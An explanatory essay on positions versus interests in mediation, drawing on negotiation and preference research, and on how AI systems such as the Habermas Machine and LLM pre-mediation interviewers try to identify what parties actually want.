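# Can AI mediators tell what people want from what they say they want?

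## What is the difference between a position and an interest?

In mediation, an outsider helps the parties to a dispute reach their own agreement. Unlike a judge or an arbitrator, a mediator cannot impose a result, and any party can walk out. Families, neighbours, companies and governments all use mediators, and in the past few years researchers and firms have begun giving parts of the job to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind current chatbots.

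Much mediation teaching relies on a distinction between positions and interests. A position is what a party demands or says it will accept. An interest is the party's reason for that position, and other outcomes might satisfy the same interest. The teaching text *Cooperative or Interest-Based Negotiation* describes positions as what you want and interests as why you want it.

*Getting to Yes*, a 1981 negotiation manual by Roger Fisher and William Ury that many courses still recommend, made the distinction famous. Fisher and Ury thought that people who bargain over positions tend to dig in, then either break off or split the difference. They advised asking why people want what they demand. In the book's best-known example, one man in a library wants a window open and another wants it shut. They argue about whether to leave it open a crack or halfway until the librarian asks each of them why.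 One wants fresh air and the other wants to avoid a draught, so the librarian opens a window in the next room.

### Follett's window

The story comes from Mary Parker Follett, an American writer on management, and the original has no librarian. In *Constructive Conflict*, Follett (1925) described sitting in one of the smaller rooms of the Harvard Library when someone else wanted the window open and Follett wanted it shut. They opened a window in the next room, where nobody was sitting. The other reader wanted more air, and Follett had nothing against an open window as such: "I simply did not want the north wind to blow directly on me."

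The mediator is a later addition, which suits a book about technique but changes the story a little. In the 1925 version, two people with no grudge against each other settle the matter themselves. Neither has anything to gain by hiding a reason, so the conflict is about as easy to resolve as any. Mediators usually arrive when the parties have stopped volunteering their reasons or have started to see an advantage in hiding them.

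Follett told the story to illustrate a theory. People deal with conflict, on this account, by domination, where one side wins, by compromise, where each side gives something up, or by integration, where both desires find a place in the solution and nobody sacrifices anything. Follett thought compromise unstable, because people who have given up part of what they want will come back for the rest. Compromise also encourages padding. In a wage dispute in Massachusetts, the lowest-paid women in the industry were earning about $8 or $9 a week, and two of their representatives demanded a minimum of $22.40. Nobody could take the figure seriously as a single raise, and it left the employers as ignorant as before of what the women thought they ought to have. Follett's remedy was to look for "the real demand as against the demand put forward", while bearing in mind that people sometimes conceal a motive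 on purpose and sometimes do not know they have it. (If a motive can be unconscious, it is less obvious that there is always a settled fact for a mediator to find.)

Follett claimed only that people could "often" integrate where they now compromise, and she gave examples but no evidence of how often. Still, her work already contains most of the later theory. *To Mary Parker Follett an Apology from a Fan* (Kluwer Mediation Blog, 2021) asks the editors of *Getting to Yes* to credit her with far more than a story about a window.

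### A tenant, a landlord and two issues

Suppose a tenant is moving out of a flat. The landlord demands to have the flat back by the end of May and to keep the whole deposit. The tenant demands to stay until the end of June and to get the whole deposit back. These demands are their positions, and they conflict on both the move-out date and the deposit.

The tenant and the landlord each divide 100 points between the two issues according to how much each issue matters to them. The tenant puts 70 on the date and 30 on the deposit. The landlord puts 20 on the date and 80 on the deposit. A party's score on each issue is the points it put there multiplied by the share of that issue it won, from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best. Its score for the whole agreement is the sum of its scores on the two issues, and joint value is the sum of both parties' scores for the agreement.

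| Agreement | Tenant | Landlord | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split both issues down the middle | 35 + 15 = 50 | 10 + 40 = 50 | 100 |
| Tenant gets the date, landlord gets the deposit | 70 | 80 | 150 |
| Landlord gets the date, tenant gets the deposit | 30 | 20 | 50 |

The split looks fair but wastes a third of the points available. In the best deal, each side gives way on what matters less to it and gains on what matters more, which negotiation researchers call logrolling. This works only because the priorities differ. If both parties had put 50 points on each issue, every possible division would have totaled 100. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) score role-played disputes by the same rule. They also measure a dispute's room for trade as 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two lists of points, which gives 0 when both parties weigh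 the issues identically and 1 when each cares only about things that don't matter to the other. The dispute between the tenant and the landlord scores about 0.39.

A mediator in this dispute could learn the parties' demands, their stated priorities or the reasons behind them, and some of these would help more than others. A mediator who hears only the demands knows that the parties disagree about everything, and will probably steer them towards the split. One who knows the stated priorities, meaning each party's own ranking or scoring of the issues, can find the deal worth 150, but still doesn't know why the date matters so much to the tenant.

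Suppose the reason is that the tenant's new flat won't be ready until the end of June. A mediator who knows this can suggest options that aren't in a table of points. For example, the landlord might have a garage where the tenant could store furniture for a month while staying with a friend. The landlord would then get the flat in May and could be generous about the deposit. The reason also shows that one of the numbers was wrong. Splitting the date means moving out in the middle of June, which the table counts as half a success, worth 35 points, but it may be worth almost nothing to somebody with nowhere to go until the end of the month.

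A mediator may have to ask "why?" more than once. Storage helps if the tenant's problem is where to put the furniture, but not much if it is where two children will sleep. The word "need" is best kept for an interest that the party cannot give up, or would still affirm after thinking it over. Housing for the children is plausibly a need in this sense, unlike the end-of-June date.

Stated priorities also deserve some caution, because they are still a party's report about itself. Hale and Gratch asked people to divide 100 points among four issues before a dispute and to state their preferences again afterwards. Bonuses depended on winning the issues that people had marked as important. The two sets of answers had an average rank correlation of only .58, where 1 means the same order both times. A person who swaps their top two issues and also their bottom two scores .60. People may have changed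 their minds during the dispute or filled in the first form carelessly, and the correlation doesn't show which. Either way, a mediator who treats the first set of points as the truth will sometimes arrange the wrong trade.

### Walking away, and talking in private

Whether a party should accept a deal depends on what it would do without one. Fisher and Ury called this the best alternative to a negotiated agreement, and it might be a lawsuit, another buyer or living with the quarrel. The reservation value is the worst deal that a party would accept rather than walk away. If the tenant thinks that going to court over the deposit would be worth 40 points after the cost and the delay, the tenant's reservation value is 40. If the landlord's is 45, both would accept the even split, both would much prefer the trade, and neither would accept the deal in the table's last row. These numbers rest on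 guesses about a court case that has not happened, so a party can easily be wrong about its own. Parties also try to keep theirs secret, because a landlord who learned that the tenant would settle for 40 would have little reason to offer 60.

Some issues need no trade because both sides want the same outcome, whether or not they know it. These are called compatible issues. For example, the tenant may dread carrying a heavy wardrobe down four flights of stairs, while the landlord would like to keep it for the next tenant. People often miss both compatible issues and trade-offs.

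A mediator can look for a party's interests by talking to each side alone, in a private meeting called a caucus. Private work that prepares a party for the joint session is usually called pre-mediation. A party may admit in a caucus what it would never say in front of the other side, but only if it trusts the mediator to keep the secret. Ellen Kim, in *What privacy leads must ask before allowing generative AI* (2026), writes that high-stakes dispute resolution relies on the assumption that the caucus room "remains a vault", and warns that unvetted AI tools can expose what people said there.

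Mediators also differ in how much they intervene. A facilitative mediator helps the parties find their own solution, while an evaluative one proposes solutions or judges the parties' cases. The labels come from a grid that the law professor Leonard Riskin published in the 1990s and reworked in *Decisionmaking in Mediation* (2003). Lande (2021), in *We Should Replace Mediation Models with a Unified Conceptual Framework*, considers them very misleading as models of mediation, though many mediators and teachers still use them. They are better suited to describing particular moves than mediators, since the same mediator can ask an open question and propose a figure later that morning.

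*AI Mediation*, a guide from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, describes a dispute between a landlord who wanted $550,000 and the guarantor of a lease, who refused to pay more than $120,000. The mediator, Myer Sankary, asked ChatGPT for a number and got $275,000. He kept it secret and asked both sides whether they would accept it, unseen, if they stayed stuck. They agreed, then went back to bargaining on their own and settled at $270,000. As far as the account goes, the settlement was based entirely on positions, because nobody had to find out what the money was for. When the only issue is a sum of money, every dollar one side gains comes from the other, and a mediator can increase the deal's total value only by bringing in something else, such as the timing of payments.

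### What AI systems do in a mediation

Most AI tools in mediation still assist a human mediator. According to the Program on Negotiation, they can suggest questions about the parties' underlying interests, propose offers and predict whether a party will accept. Researchers have gone further by having AI systems mediate live exchanges, interview the parties privately beforehand and draft joint texts.

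Hale and Gratch tested an AI mediator in live, role-played disputes. Each human participant played an online seller, and an LLM played a customer who had bought a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believed that the wrong one had arrived. The seller thought the customer had misread the listing, and each had posted a bad review of the other. In some disputes, a second AI system mediated. After each message, one model rated from one to ten whether to step in, and if the score was above seven, a larger model wrote to the parties.

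The researchers gave this mediator, like the human mediators in the study, both sides' points, so it did not have to discover anyone's priorities. For example, sellers on average put 30 points on getting the buyer's review taken down, while buyers put only 14 on keeping it up. But people cared about more than the points. In one published exchange, which a human mediated, both sides had accepted a full refund in return for the jersey, and the talks still collapsed. The seller complained that the buyer had never got in touch before posting the review, which was not covered by any of the four issues that carried points.

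The private interviewer works earlier and talks with only one side. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, built one for pre-mediation, which they say mediators often skip for lack of time and money. They cite Wissler and Hinshaw's survey of more than 1,000 mediators, in which 34% held no substantive talks before the session in civil cases and 61% held none in family cases. Participants in their experiments imagined themselves as one of three roommates in conflict over chores, quiet hours and guests. One LLM module talks with the person, first building rapport, then covering preferences, possible trade-offs and how the others might see things. A second module checks each reply before it is sent and rejects it if, for instance, it contains two questions or accepts a vague answer. At the end, another module writes a report for the human mediator that includes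 the interests it has identified.

The system gathers information through elicitation and inference. Elicitation means getting a party to express its interests through questions, choices or drafts it can correct, and the system does this in conversation. Inference means working out a party's interests from its words and offers without asking directly. A prediction module does this in the background, estimating the person's priorities, emotional state and readiness to cooperate, among other things. These estimates form a party model, which is a mediator's working picture of what one party wants, believes and would accept. The system has no information about what the other roommates want, so someone has to compare the separate reports to find out which trades are possible.

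An AI system acting as a drafter writes a text that several people might all endorse. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built to find common ground on political questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it. One model generates a batch of candidate group statements, 32 for example, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings like votes in an election. The members then rank the leading candidates themselves, criticize the winner in writing, and rank revised versions.

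The system combines rankings rather than strengths of preference, partly because, as Tessler and colleagues point out, it is questionable to weigh the strength of one person's preference directly against another's. Adding the tenant's 70 to the landlord's 80 assumes that the two can be compared this way. The assumption is harmless there because both people do better under the trade than under the split, but it would matter a great deal if an agreement helped one and hurt the other.

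Tessler and colleagues do not discuss how to gather opinions and assume that other systems or people will do it. The Habermas Machine therefore starts with the reasons people chose to write down, and gets more information only if somebody objects to a draft. Commercial drafting tools can be even more limited. In May, the American Arbitration Association (2026) launched one that writes the agreement to enter mediation, which the parties sign before anyone has asked them what they want.

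## Is there a fact about what a party really needs?

To judge how well a mediator, human or AI, has understood a party, we need a correct answer to compare the mediator's interpretation with. In an experiment, researchers can give each player a sheet listing how many points each outcome is worth, then check the mediator's guesses against it. Real parties have no such sheet, and it isn't obvious what would count as the correct answer for them.

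A mediator might conclude that the tenant who wants to stay until the end of June mainly wants to avoid a gap between two homes. This might be right because the tenant would say so to a good interviewer, who would ask not just about the builder's delay but about where the two children would sleep. By this standard, the tenant has the final say on what they want, and a mediator can apply it in an afternoon. But it misses anything the tenant is hiding or hasn't noticed.

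Economists often prefer to look at what people choose rather than what they say they want. Suppose the landlord offers $600 for a move in mid-June and the tenant accepts. The gap may have mattered less than the tenant said, or the tenant may have needed cash that week, or may not have known that two weeks in a hotel would cost $1,500. A choice shows which available option someone took, given what they believed at the time, but people can make the same choice for very different reasons.

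The mediator could instead go by what the tenant would endorse after reflection, knowing the hotel prices and the children's exam timetable. If the tenant thinks a week later that taking the $600 was a mistake, most people would trust the later view. But nobody can observe what the tenant would conclude after ideal reflection, and that conclusion might depend on which facts came up first.

An outside standard does not depend on the tenant's opinions. A housing charity might hold that the family needs a secure home, whatever the tenant says, accepts or comes to think. But someone has to write the standard, and a mediator who relies on it may overrule the person it is meant to help.

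In this dispute, the mediator's reading matches what the tenant said and the tenant's view on reflection, but not what the tenant chose. It is too narrow by the charity's standard, because a family that has moved every year for five years has a bigger problem than a few weeks in June.

### Burton's needs

The best-known outside standard in conflict research comes from John Burton, an Australian diplomat who became an academic. In *Conflict Resolution*, he argues that people have needs, above all for recognition and identity, which they will find other ways to pursue if institutions frustrate them. He distinguishes disputes over physical resources from conflicts over needs, and says bargaining works only for disputes. People often describe a conflict as a dispute. Divorcing couples argue about property, and workers strike for higher wages when the trouble is how managers treat them. A mediator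 who found a trade on wages would leave that trouble unresolved.

Burton's theory is more hopeful than it sounds, because recognition is not scarce. If the tenant wrote to the landlord three times about damp and never got an answer, an apology might help a good deal, and the landlord could offer one without giving up anything in the table of points.

At least one case supports Burton. According to Avruch (2006), in *Toward an Expanded "Canon" of Negotiation Theory*, Burton argued from the 1970s onwards that any nonviolent end to apartheid would have to address the fears of white South Africans. This view was unpopular among people who wanted apartheid gone, but Avruch thinks the way Nelson Mandela managed the transition bore it out.

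Burton held that needs are universal while their "satisfiers", the particular things that meet them, vary between cultures. Rubenstein, in *Basic Human Needs*, objects that ideas such as identity and security are abstractions from those particular things, so if the satisfiers depend on culture, the needs do too. The theorists also disagree about which needs to list. Burton concentrates on three or four, while the peace researcher Johan Galtung adds welfare, freedom and meaning, and each addition makes it harder to tell a need from a strong wish. Rubenstein proposes calling something a need when going without it would be personally or socially destructive, which he admits takes political and moral judgment. That seems reasonable, but it means a mediator can't identify needs from facts about human nature alone.

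Even a correct list of needs might not help much with a particular dispute. Avruch imagines a couple, each devout in a different religion, who must decide which one to raise their child in. Both need religious meaning, but knowing this doesn't help them decide. Rubenstein's example is the Oslo peace process, in which Israeli and Palestinian negotiators tried to satisfy both peoples' needs for identity and security. They worked from a largely secular idea of identity, and so underestimated how explosive the status of Jerusalem would be. A mediator can use a list of needs as a reminder of what to ask about, but still needs the parties' answers.

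### Do questions find preferences or create them?

Asking people what they want makes sense if they already know. Psychologists quote an old joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." In his 1995 review *The Construction of Preference*, Paul Slovic takes the third umpire's view of preferences, that people form them only when asked, at least for decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar.

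Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran one of the central experiments at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. Gamblers chose between two bets. The safer bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth nine chips on average, and the gamblers chose them about equally often. But when they named the lowest price they would accept for each bet, they priced the long shot higher 88% of the time. Even among people who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot.

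The reversals probably happen because people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the odds. When researchers replaced the money with prizes such as a dinner for two, the reversal rate fell from 41% to 24%. Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, tried to discredit the finding by correcting for 13 possible faults in the earlier experiments, but the reversals still occurred.

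A mediator can easily run into the same thing. The tenant may rank the issues differently when asked to choose ("Would you rather have the extra month or the whole deposit?") than when asked to name a price ("How much would the landlord have to pay you to leave a month early?"). In another experiment that Slovic describes, 41% of participants preferred cleaner air to a better computer when they had to choose, yet put a higher cash value on the computer. It is hard to say which answer reflected what they really preferred.

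This doesn't mean that people have no preferences. In one careful study, only about 10% of the reversals involved preferences that ran in a circle, and most of the rest came from people overpricing the long shot. Reversals also disappeared in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Disputes such as divorces offer little of that, since few people go through them often enough to become consistent.

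A better reply is that people can construct a preference well or badly. Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people who design surveys of public values should see themselves as architects rather than archaeologists, helping respondents build an answer they can defend. By analogy, a tenant who has seen the prices, answered both kinds of question and noticed the discrepancy can arrive at a preference that deserves respect, even if it didn't exist beforehand. But the mediator has then helped to make that preference, and could steer the tenant while doing so. The philosopher Douglas MacLean concluded that a doctor who helps to construct a patient's preferences should do so consciously and without dominating the patient, but he offered no simple rules for how.

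Constructed preferences may also be short-lived. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that preferences that shifted while people were making a decision returned to their starting point within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. The changes in stated priorities that Hale and Gratch saw during a single dispute may have been similarly temporary. An agreement usually has to outlast such shifts, so it is worth asking the tenant again after a few days.

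### Wanting less after having less

Some preferences last for decades and are still suspect. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour to illustrate adaptive preferences, which people form without noticing because they make a situation easier to bear. The economist Amartya Sen pointed to a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half the widowers but only 2.5% of the widows described their health as poor or indifferent. Sen did not conclude that the widows were healthier. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote about Jayamma, a brick-kiln worker in Kerala who did heavier work than the men for less pay and didn't protest because she saw this as the way things were.

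The table of points could reflect an adaptive preference. The tenant put only 30 points on the deposit. If that is because every previous landlord kept it, then this landlord benefits from the tenant's low expectations in the trade worth 150 points, and a mediator could not detect the problem from the arithmetic.

But wanting less isn't always a sign of damage. Elster distinguished unnoticed adaptation from deliberately changing what one wants, and Slovic cites the Talmud's saying that a rich person is one who is content with their portion. Mediators who treat every modest wish as a sign of damage will insult people who have thought about their lives and accepted them. Nussbaum's remedy was a list of central human capabilities that every society should secure, but any such list raises the same question put to Burton about who gets to write it.

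A less ambitious remedy is to give the tenant information, such as the law on deposits and how much tenants usually recover, and then ask again. If the tenant now cares far more about the deposit, the 30 points reflected low expectations. If nothing changes, the mediator has no good reason to overrule the tenant. Some facilitative mediators would feel uneasy even about this, because the information helps one side.

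### When the mediator defines the problem

Robert Baruch Bush and Joseph Folger complain instead that mediators shape disputes to suit the solutions they know how to produce. In their 1994 book, *The Promise of Mediation*, they argued that mediators who see their job as solving problems size up a case early, looking for things that could go into an agreement, and let the rest drop. Such a mediator would probably drop the three unanswered letters about damp, since no clause in a settlement can answer them. In *Transformative Mediation*, a later assessment of their own work, Folger and Bush (2014) say they based the critique on research into what mediators did in practice, which showed that supposedly facilitative mediators had become highly directive.

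Their alternative rests on a theory about what parties want. According to Bush and Folger (2010), in *Transformative Mediation*, conflict makes people feel weak and become self-absorbed, and each of these makes the other worse. They argue that parties most want a mediator to help them reverse this spiral. A transformative mediator therefore follows the parties' conversation and supports moments when someone becomes clearer and more decisive ("empowerment") or more open to the other person ("recognition").

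The United States Postal Service adopted the approach for workplace disputes in 1997. Most participants felt that the mediator had helped them clarify their goals and understand the other person, and two-thirds expected a lasting improvement in the relationship. Folger and Bush acknowledge that this evidence consists mostly of self-reports from parties and mediators, because confidentiality rules kept researchers from observing or recording the sessions.

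A defender of problem-solving can reply that this is an argument against doing it badly, since a mediator can ask about the letters and treat the answer as an interest. Some parties do come about the money, and Folger and Bush agree that a mediator should support people who want to concentrate on a settlement.

The theory also has a weakness of its own, which is that Bush and Folger apply one reading of what people want underneath what they say to nearly everyone in advance. They write that parties may not say outright that they want better interaction, and more often ask for "closure". They support this reading with research, but they also say that explaining why people care so much about interaction takes them into "the realm of belief or ideology".

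Their complaint still matters when assessing a mediator's reading, because a list of interests that includes only what an agreement could deliver is probably incomplete. Mamo (2024) goes further and argues that mediation should aim for more than party autonomy. Mamo wants it to move from joint problem-solving to "joint problem-posing", where the parties reason together about what the conflict is. On that approach, the mediator's definition of the problem is a draft that the parties should get to see.

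### When the position is the interest

In every case so far, there has been something behind the demand. Provis (1996), in *Interests vs positions*, warns that looking past positions can be counterproductive. He finds the terms "interests" and "positions" ambiguous, and argues that positions are useful in communication and in bargaining between groups. Some negotiations also depend on values and perceptions rather than interests. For example, a union leader who has promised members a 5% raise has a reason to get 5% that has little to do with what the money would buy. The law professor Jennifer Reynolds similarly observes that commitments can themselves become interests.

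The psychologists Dean Pruitt and Sung Hee Kim, whose view Avruch describes, would answer that interests form a kind of tree, with deeper interests beneath others. The mediator moves up or down the tree until the parties reach interests that one agreement can serve. The union leader's deeper interest is keeping the members' trust, and a different package might protect that. This answer works well for the union leader, but if every motive counts as an interest, the claim that interests lie behind positions can never turn out to be false. Avruch doubts that the devout couple's religious values reduce to interests in any useful way.

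Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested what happens when a mediator treats such values as tradeable. They surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All opposed compromise on the issues in question, but only some held those issues sacred, meaning that they rejected any trade, however much it would benefit their people. This was the view of 46% of the settlers on giving up land, 54% of the students on both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return, and roughly 80% of the refugees on the right of return.

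The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one experiment with settlers, the basic version had Israel give up 99% of the West Bank, live alongside a Palestinian state, and absorb no refugees. A sweetened version added a billion dollars a year from the United States for 100 years. In the symbolic version, the Palestinians instead gave up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them. Since the basic deal already said Israel would absorb no refugees, this concession was meant to change nothing in practice.

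The material sweetener reduced opposition among people who didn't hold the issue sacred, but it made those who did angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. This happened among settlers, students and refugees, and in some versions the sweetener was a life free of violence rather than cash. Among those who held the issue sacred, the symbolic concession roughly halved students' odds of intense anger and disgust at the deal, and cut settlers' odds of intense support for violence to about a quarter of what they were without it. Participants did not become more confident that the deal would be carried out, so the concession seems to have mattered for its own sake.

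These were survey reactions to imaginary deals, and people who were less outraged by a deal would not necessarily have accepted it. Still, the results explain why a mediator can do harm by looking for an underlying interest that isn't there. If someone wants to keep the land because they believe it is holy and that giving it up is forbidden, no other outcome would serve that reason. Their position is itself their interest, and offering compensation implies that something holy has a price.

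The symbolic concessions suggest that a mediator might instead look for gestures a party wants from the other side, such as an apology. Ginges and colleagues quote Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, who said in 2006 that Israel should first apologize for what happened to the Palestinians in 1948, "and then we can talk about negotiating over our right of return". *Do Negotiation Interventions Matter?*, an experiment with 127 pairs of negotiators, offers similar evidence from a much calmer setting. Pairs generally reached worse joint outcomes when the conflict was about values than when it was about resources, but pairs with a value conflict did better after an exercise in affirming the other side.

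### A test that a mediator could fail

None of the four standards works alone, but a mediator can combine the most usable parts of two of them. The mediator shows the party its reading in plain words, lets the party correct it, and asks again after the party has had time to think and learn the relevant facts. The reading passes if the party accepts it both times. The preference must outlast the conversation, but it need not have existed beforehand. Preferences faded quickly in the experiments by Simon and colleagues, so the mediator should probably wait at least a week before asking again.

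The reading also has to be specific enough to be wrong. Almost anyone will agree that they want fair treatment, but the tenant might reject the claim "You would leave in the middle of June if the children had somewhere to sleep", and the landlord could do something about it.

A party can reject a true reading because it is embarrassing, or because admitting it would weaken the party's bargaining position. People also accept false readings out of politeness or tiredness, or because the mediator's version is more flattering than their own. Waiting a week helps with tiredness but much less with flattery. Adaptive preferences are a harder problem, since Jayamma might have passed the test every year for decades. A party can also change its mind because circumstances have changed. If the builder finishes early, the tenant will no longer care about June, though the reading was right in May.

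When the party is a group, it may not be clear whose acceptance counts. A union leader can agree with every word of the mediator's summary, and still agree a week later, only for the members to vote it down.

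## How well do negotiators read each other's interests?

Researchers can avoid many of these difficulties in the laboratory by deciding what the parties want. In *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent*, Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues (2008) had business students play a recruiter and a job candidate who had to agree on eight issues. Each player had a private sheet showing how many points every outcome was worth to them. On two issues, including salary, the players wanted opposite things and cared equally. Two more were compatible, meaning that both players wanted the same outcome. For example, both wanted the candidate to work in San Francisco, though neither knew this about the other. The remaining four allowed trades. The bonus was worth up to 4,000 points to the candidate but only 1,600 to the recruiter, and vacation time was the other way round. Both players therefore did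 better if the candidate got the full bonus and the recruiter got their preferred vacation terms than if they split the difference on each, as with the tenant and the landlord.

A researcher can use the sheets to measure misreading directly, by asking each negotiator to estimate the other's points, or indirectly, by counting the points that a pair failed to collect. The indirect measure is convenient but less trustworthy, because two people can understand each other perfectly and still run out of time, or reach a good deal without understanding much. *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations* (Yao, Brett and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments by Dean Pruitt in which some negotiators proposed one package after another at the same level of profit to themselves, then accepted a slightly lower profit and tried again. This sometimes led them to an excellent trade even though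 they had no insight into the other side's priorities.

Most of this research also uses the word "interests" more narrowly than mediators do. Points on a sheet record how much someone wants an outcome, which is closer to a stated priority than to a reason for wanting it.

### The fixed-pie assumption

Leigh Thompson, a professor at Northwestern University, did much of the early work on how negotiators misread each other's interests. In *Social perception in negotiation*, Thompson and Hastie (1990) ran two studies of what negotiators believe about each other and how those beliefs affect outcomes. Most participants arrived expecting the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Researchers call this the fixed-pie assumption, because people who hold it think they are dividing something of fixed size.

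In the job negotiation, the assumption could lead a recruiter to make two mistakes. The recruiter might suppose that the candidate cares as much about vacation as the recruiter does, and guess that it is worth 4,000 points to the candidate when it is worth 1,600. Thompson and Hastie call this the fixed-sum error. The recruiter might also suppose that the candidate wants to work anywhere but San Francisco, which is the incompatibility error. The two errors appeared to be unrelated, so a negotiator who has learned to look for trades may still miss an issue on which both sides want the same thing.

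Negotiators often corrected their false beliefs, mostly within the first few minutes, and those who learned early earned more than those who learned late. In a companion paper, *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, Thompson and Hastie analyzed comments that participants made aloud as they negotiated. By the five-minute mark, the comments of biased and accurate negotiators already differed in six ways. Thompson and Hastie concluded that a novice's false beliefs need not do much harm if the novice drops them early. But the researchers didn't assign people to learn early or late, so the early learners may have already been better negotiators or happened to face someone talkative.

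Politicians can make this assumption as well as students. *The Mythical Fixed Pie* (Bazerman, 2003) quotes the congressman Floyd Spence on a proposed nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union. Spence reasoned that the Russians would accept only a treaty that suited them, and "if it is in their best interests, it can't be in our best interest." One likely cause is that people fill gaps in their information from their own point of view, as De Dreu (2014) notes in a review of negotiation research. For example, someone who badly wants a high salary may assume the employer wants just as badly to pay a low one.

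Negotiators may be less likely to assume a fixed pie, in which one party's gain is another's loss, when there are more than two parties. Carnegie Mellon University describes three studies that compared pairs with larger groups. People in the groups started with less of a fixed-pie assumption, but their agreements were only about as efficient as those the pairs reached. The groups may have lost their advantage because each extra person adds another set of priorities to work out.

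### Losing on an issue where both sides agree

Negotiators can fail to notice that they want the same thing. Bazerman describes a simulation by Thompson in which pairs negotiated eight issues, two of them compatible, meaning that both sides preferred the same outcome. Yet 39% of pairs failed to settle on that outcome for at least one of the two. Even the pairs who settled on it for both issues often thought they had beaten the other side, so they may have overestimated how persuasive they were.

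In another of Bazerman's examples, a company wants to train its employees more so they can do a wider range of work, and the employees want more training because it would make their jobs more secure. But an employee who assumes that management will resist may ask for less training than both sides want, and management may agree.

*Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviewed 32 experiments on agreements in which both sides do worse because they fail to take advantage of an interest they share. It found that these agreements are widespread. This is one of the better-supported findings in the field.

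Unaided negotiators can still do fairly well, though. In the job negotiation run by Galinsky and colleagues, some recruiters were told only to think carefully about their own role. Their pairs collected an average of 10,961 of the 13,200 available points, or 83%, but only 12% of these pairs found the best possible deal. A mediator could add modest value for such people in most cases, and a lot only where something had gone badly wrong.

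### Asking, telling and the cost of telling

Talking about priorities helps negotiators understand each other's interests. In *Information exchange in negotiation* (1991), Thompson first told both members of a pair to give information about their interests, or both to seek it. In a second experiment, Thompson told only one member to give or seek information. Giving and seeking both made negotiators' judgments more accurate and led to agreements worth more to the pair, and the improvement was significant even when only one person made the effort.

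Thompson, Peterson and Brodt (1996), in *Team negotiation*, found that negotiators exchanged more information, made more accurate judgments and created more joint value when at least one side was a team rather than an individual. Teams of friends made less accurate judgments than teams of people who weren't friends, and private team meetings did not help. A party that brings a friend to mediation for support may get little help reading the other side.

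Negotiators are usually said to hold back information because they fear exploitation, and the evidence on whether they should is mixed. *Tactical behavior and negotiation outcomes* (Weingart, Thompson and colleagues, 1990) found that sharing information seemed to make agreements more efficient, while the amount of information a party gave away made no difference to its share of the outcome. But *The Information Dilemma in Negotiations* (Murnighan, Babcock and colleagues, 1999) found in two experiments that revealing their preferences left negotiators worse off. Experienced negotiators did much better than naive ones, especially when the issues offered little to trade and the incentives were large.

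Both results are plausible, because a disclosure can help or hurt a negotiator depending on what it reveals. A job candidate who says the bonus matters more than vacation points to a trade that helps both sides, while admitting a desperate need for the job only weakens the candidate's bargaining position. People who have just met their opponent may struggle to tell useful disclosures from dangerous ones, and some will sensibly say nothing.

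### Imagining the other side's view

Perspective-taking, or trying to see a situation as another person sees it, looks like a way around this problem because nobody has to disclose anything. Most people expect it to work. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) described tests of reading other minds to 336 people, and about 68% predicted that test-takers told to put themselves in the other person's shoes would be more accurate.

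Eyal and colleagues then ran 25 experiments and found no consistent benefit from trying to take another person's perspective. Participants tried to judge emotions from faces and postures, tell real smiles from fake ones, spot lies, and predict the tastes of strangers and partners. Across all the experiments, those told to take the other's perspective were slightly less accurate than those who were not, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They often relied less on their own views, but this did not make their judgments more accurate.

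The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner directly. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted the other's answers to 20 opinion questions on a seven-point scale. Before predicting, some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view, and others spent that time asking their partner about all or half of the questions.

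| What the predictor did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | Thought they got right |
|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the questions (two groups) | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all the questions | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Guessing at random would get about three right. The couples had been together for ten years on average, but they did barely better than that when they imagined their partner's answers. Asking helped only with the questions the couple had discussed, partly because the researchers had chosen questions whose answers were unrelated to each other. Confidence hardly tracked accuracy, and people who had been told the answers were not much more confident than people who had imagined them.

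The conditions here favored asking, because nobody gained by hiding an opinion about consumer products. Asking may also have changed some of the answers. Partners who had discussed all the questions gave more similar opinions afterwards than partners who had not (average correlation of .44 against .31). This fits Slovic's view that people partly construct their preferences when asked about them.

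These results seem to clash with those of Galinsky and colleagues, who found that perspective-taking helped negotiators. In one of their experiments, 76 pairs of business students negotiated the sale of a gas station. The buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum, so they couldn't agree on price alone. But the seller wanted money for a sailing trip and would need a job afterwards, and the buyer wanted to hire managers, so a lower price with a promise of work would suit them both. Of all the set-ups in this research, this one is closest to what a mediator does, because the players have to discover each other's reasons rather than a number.

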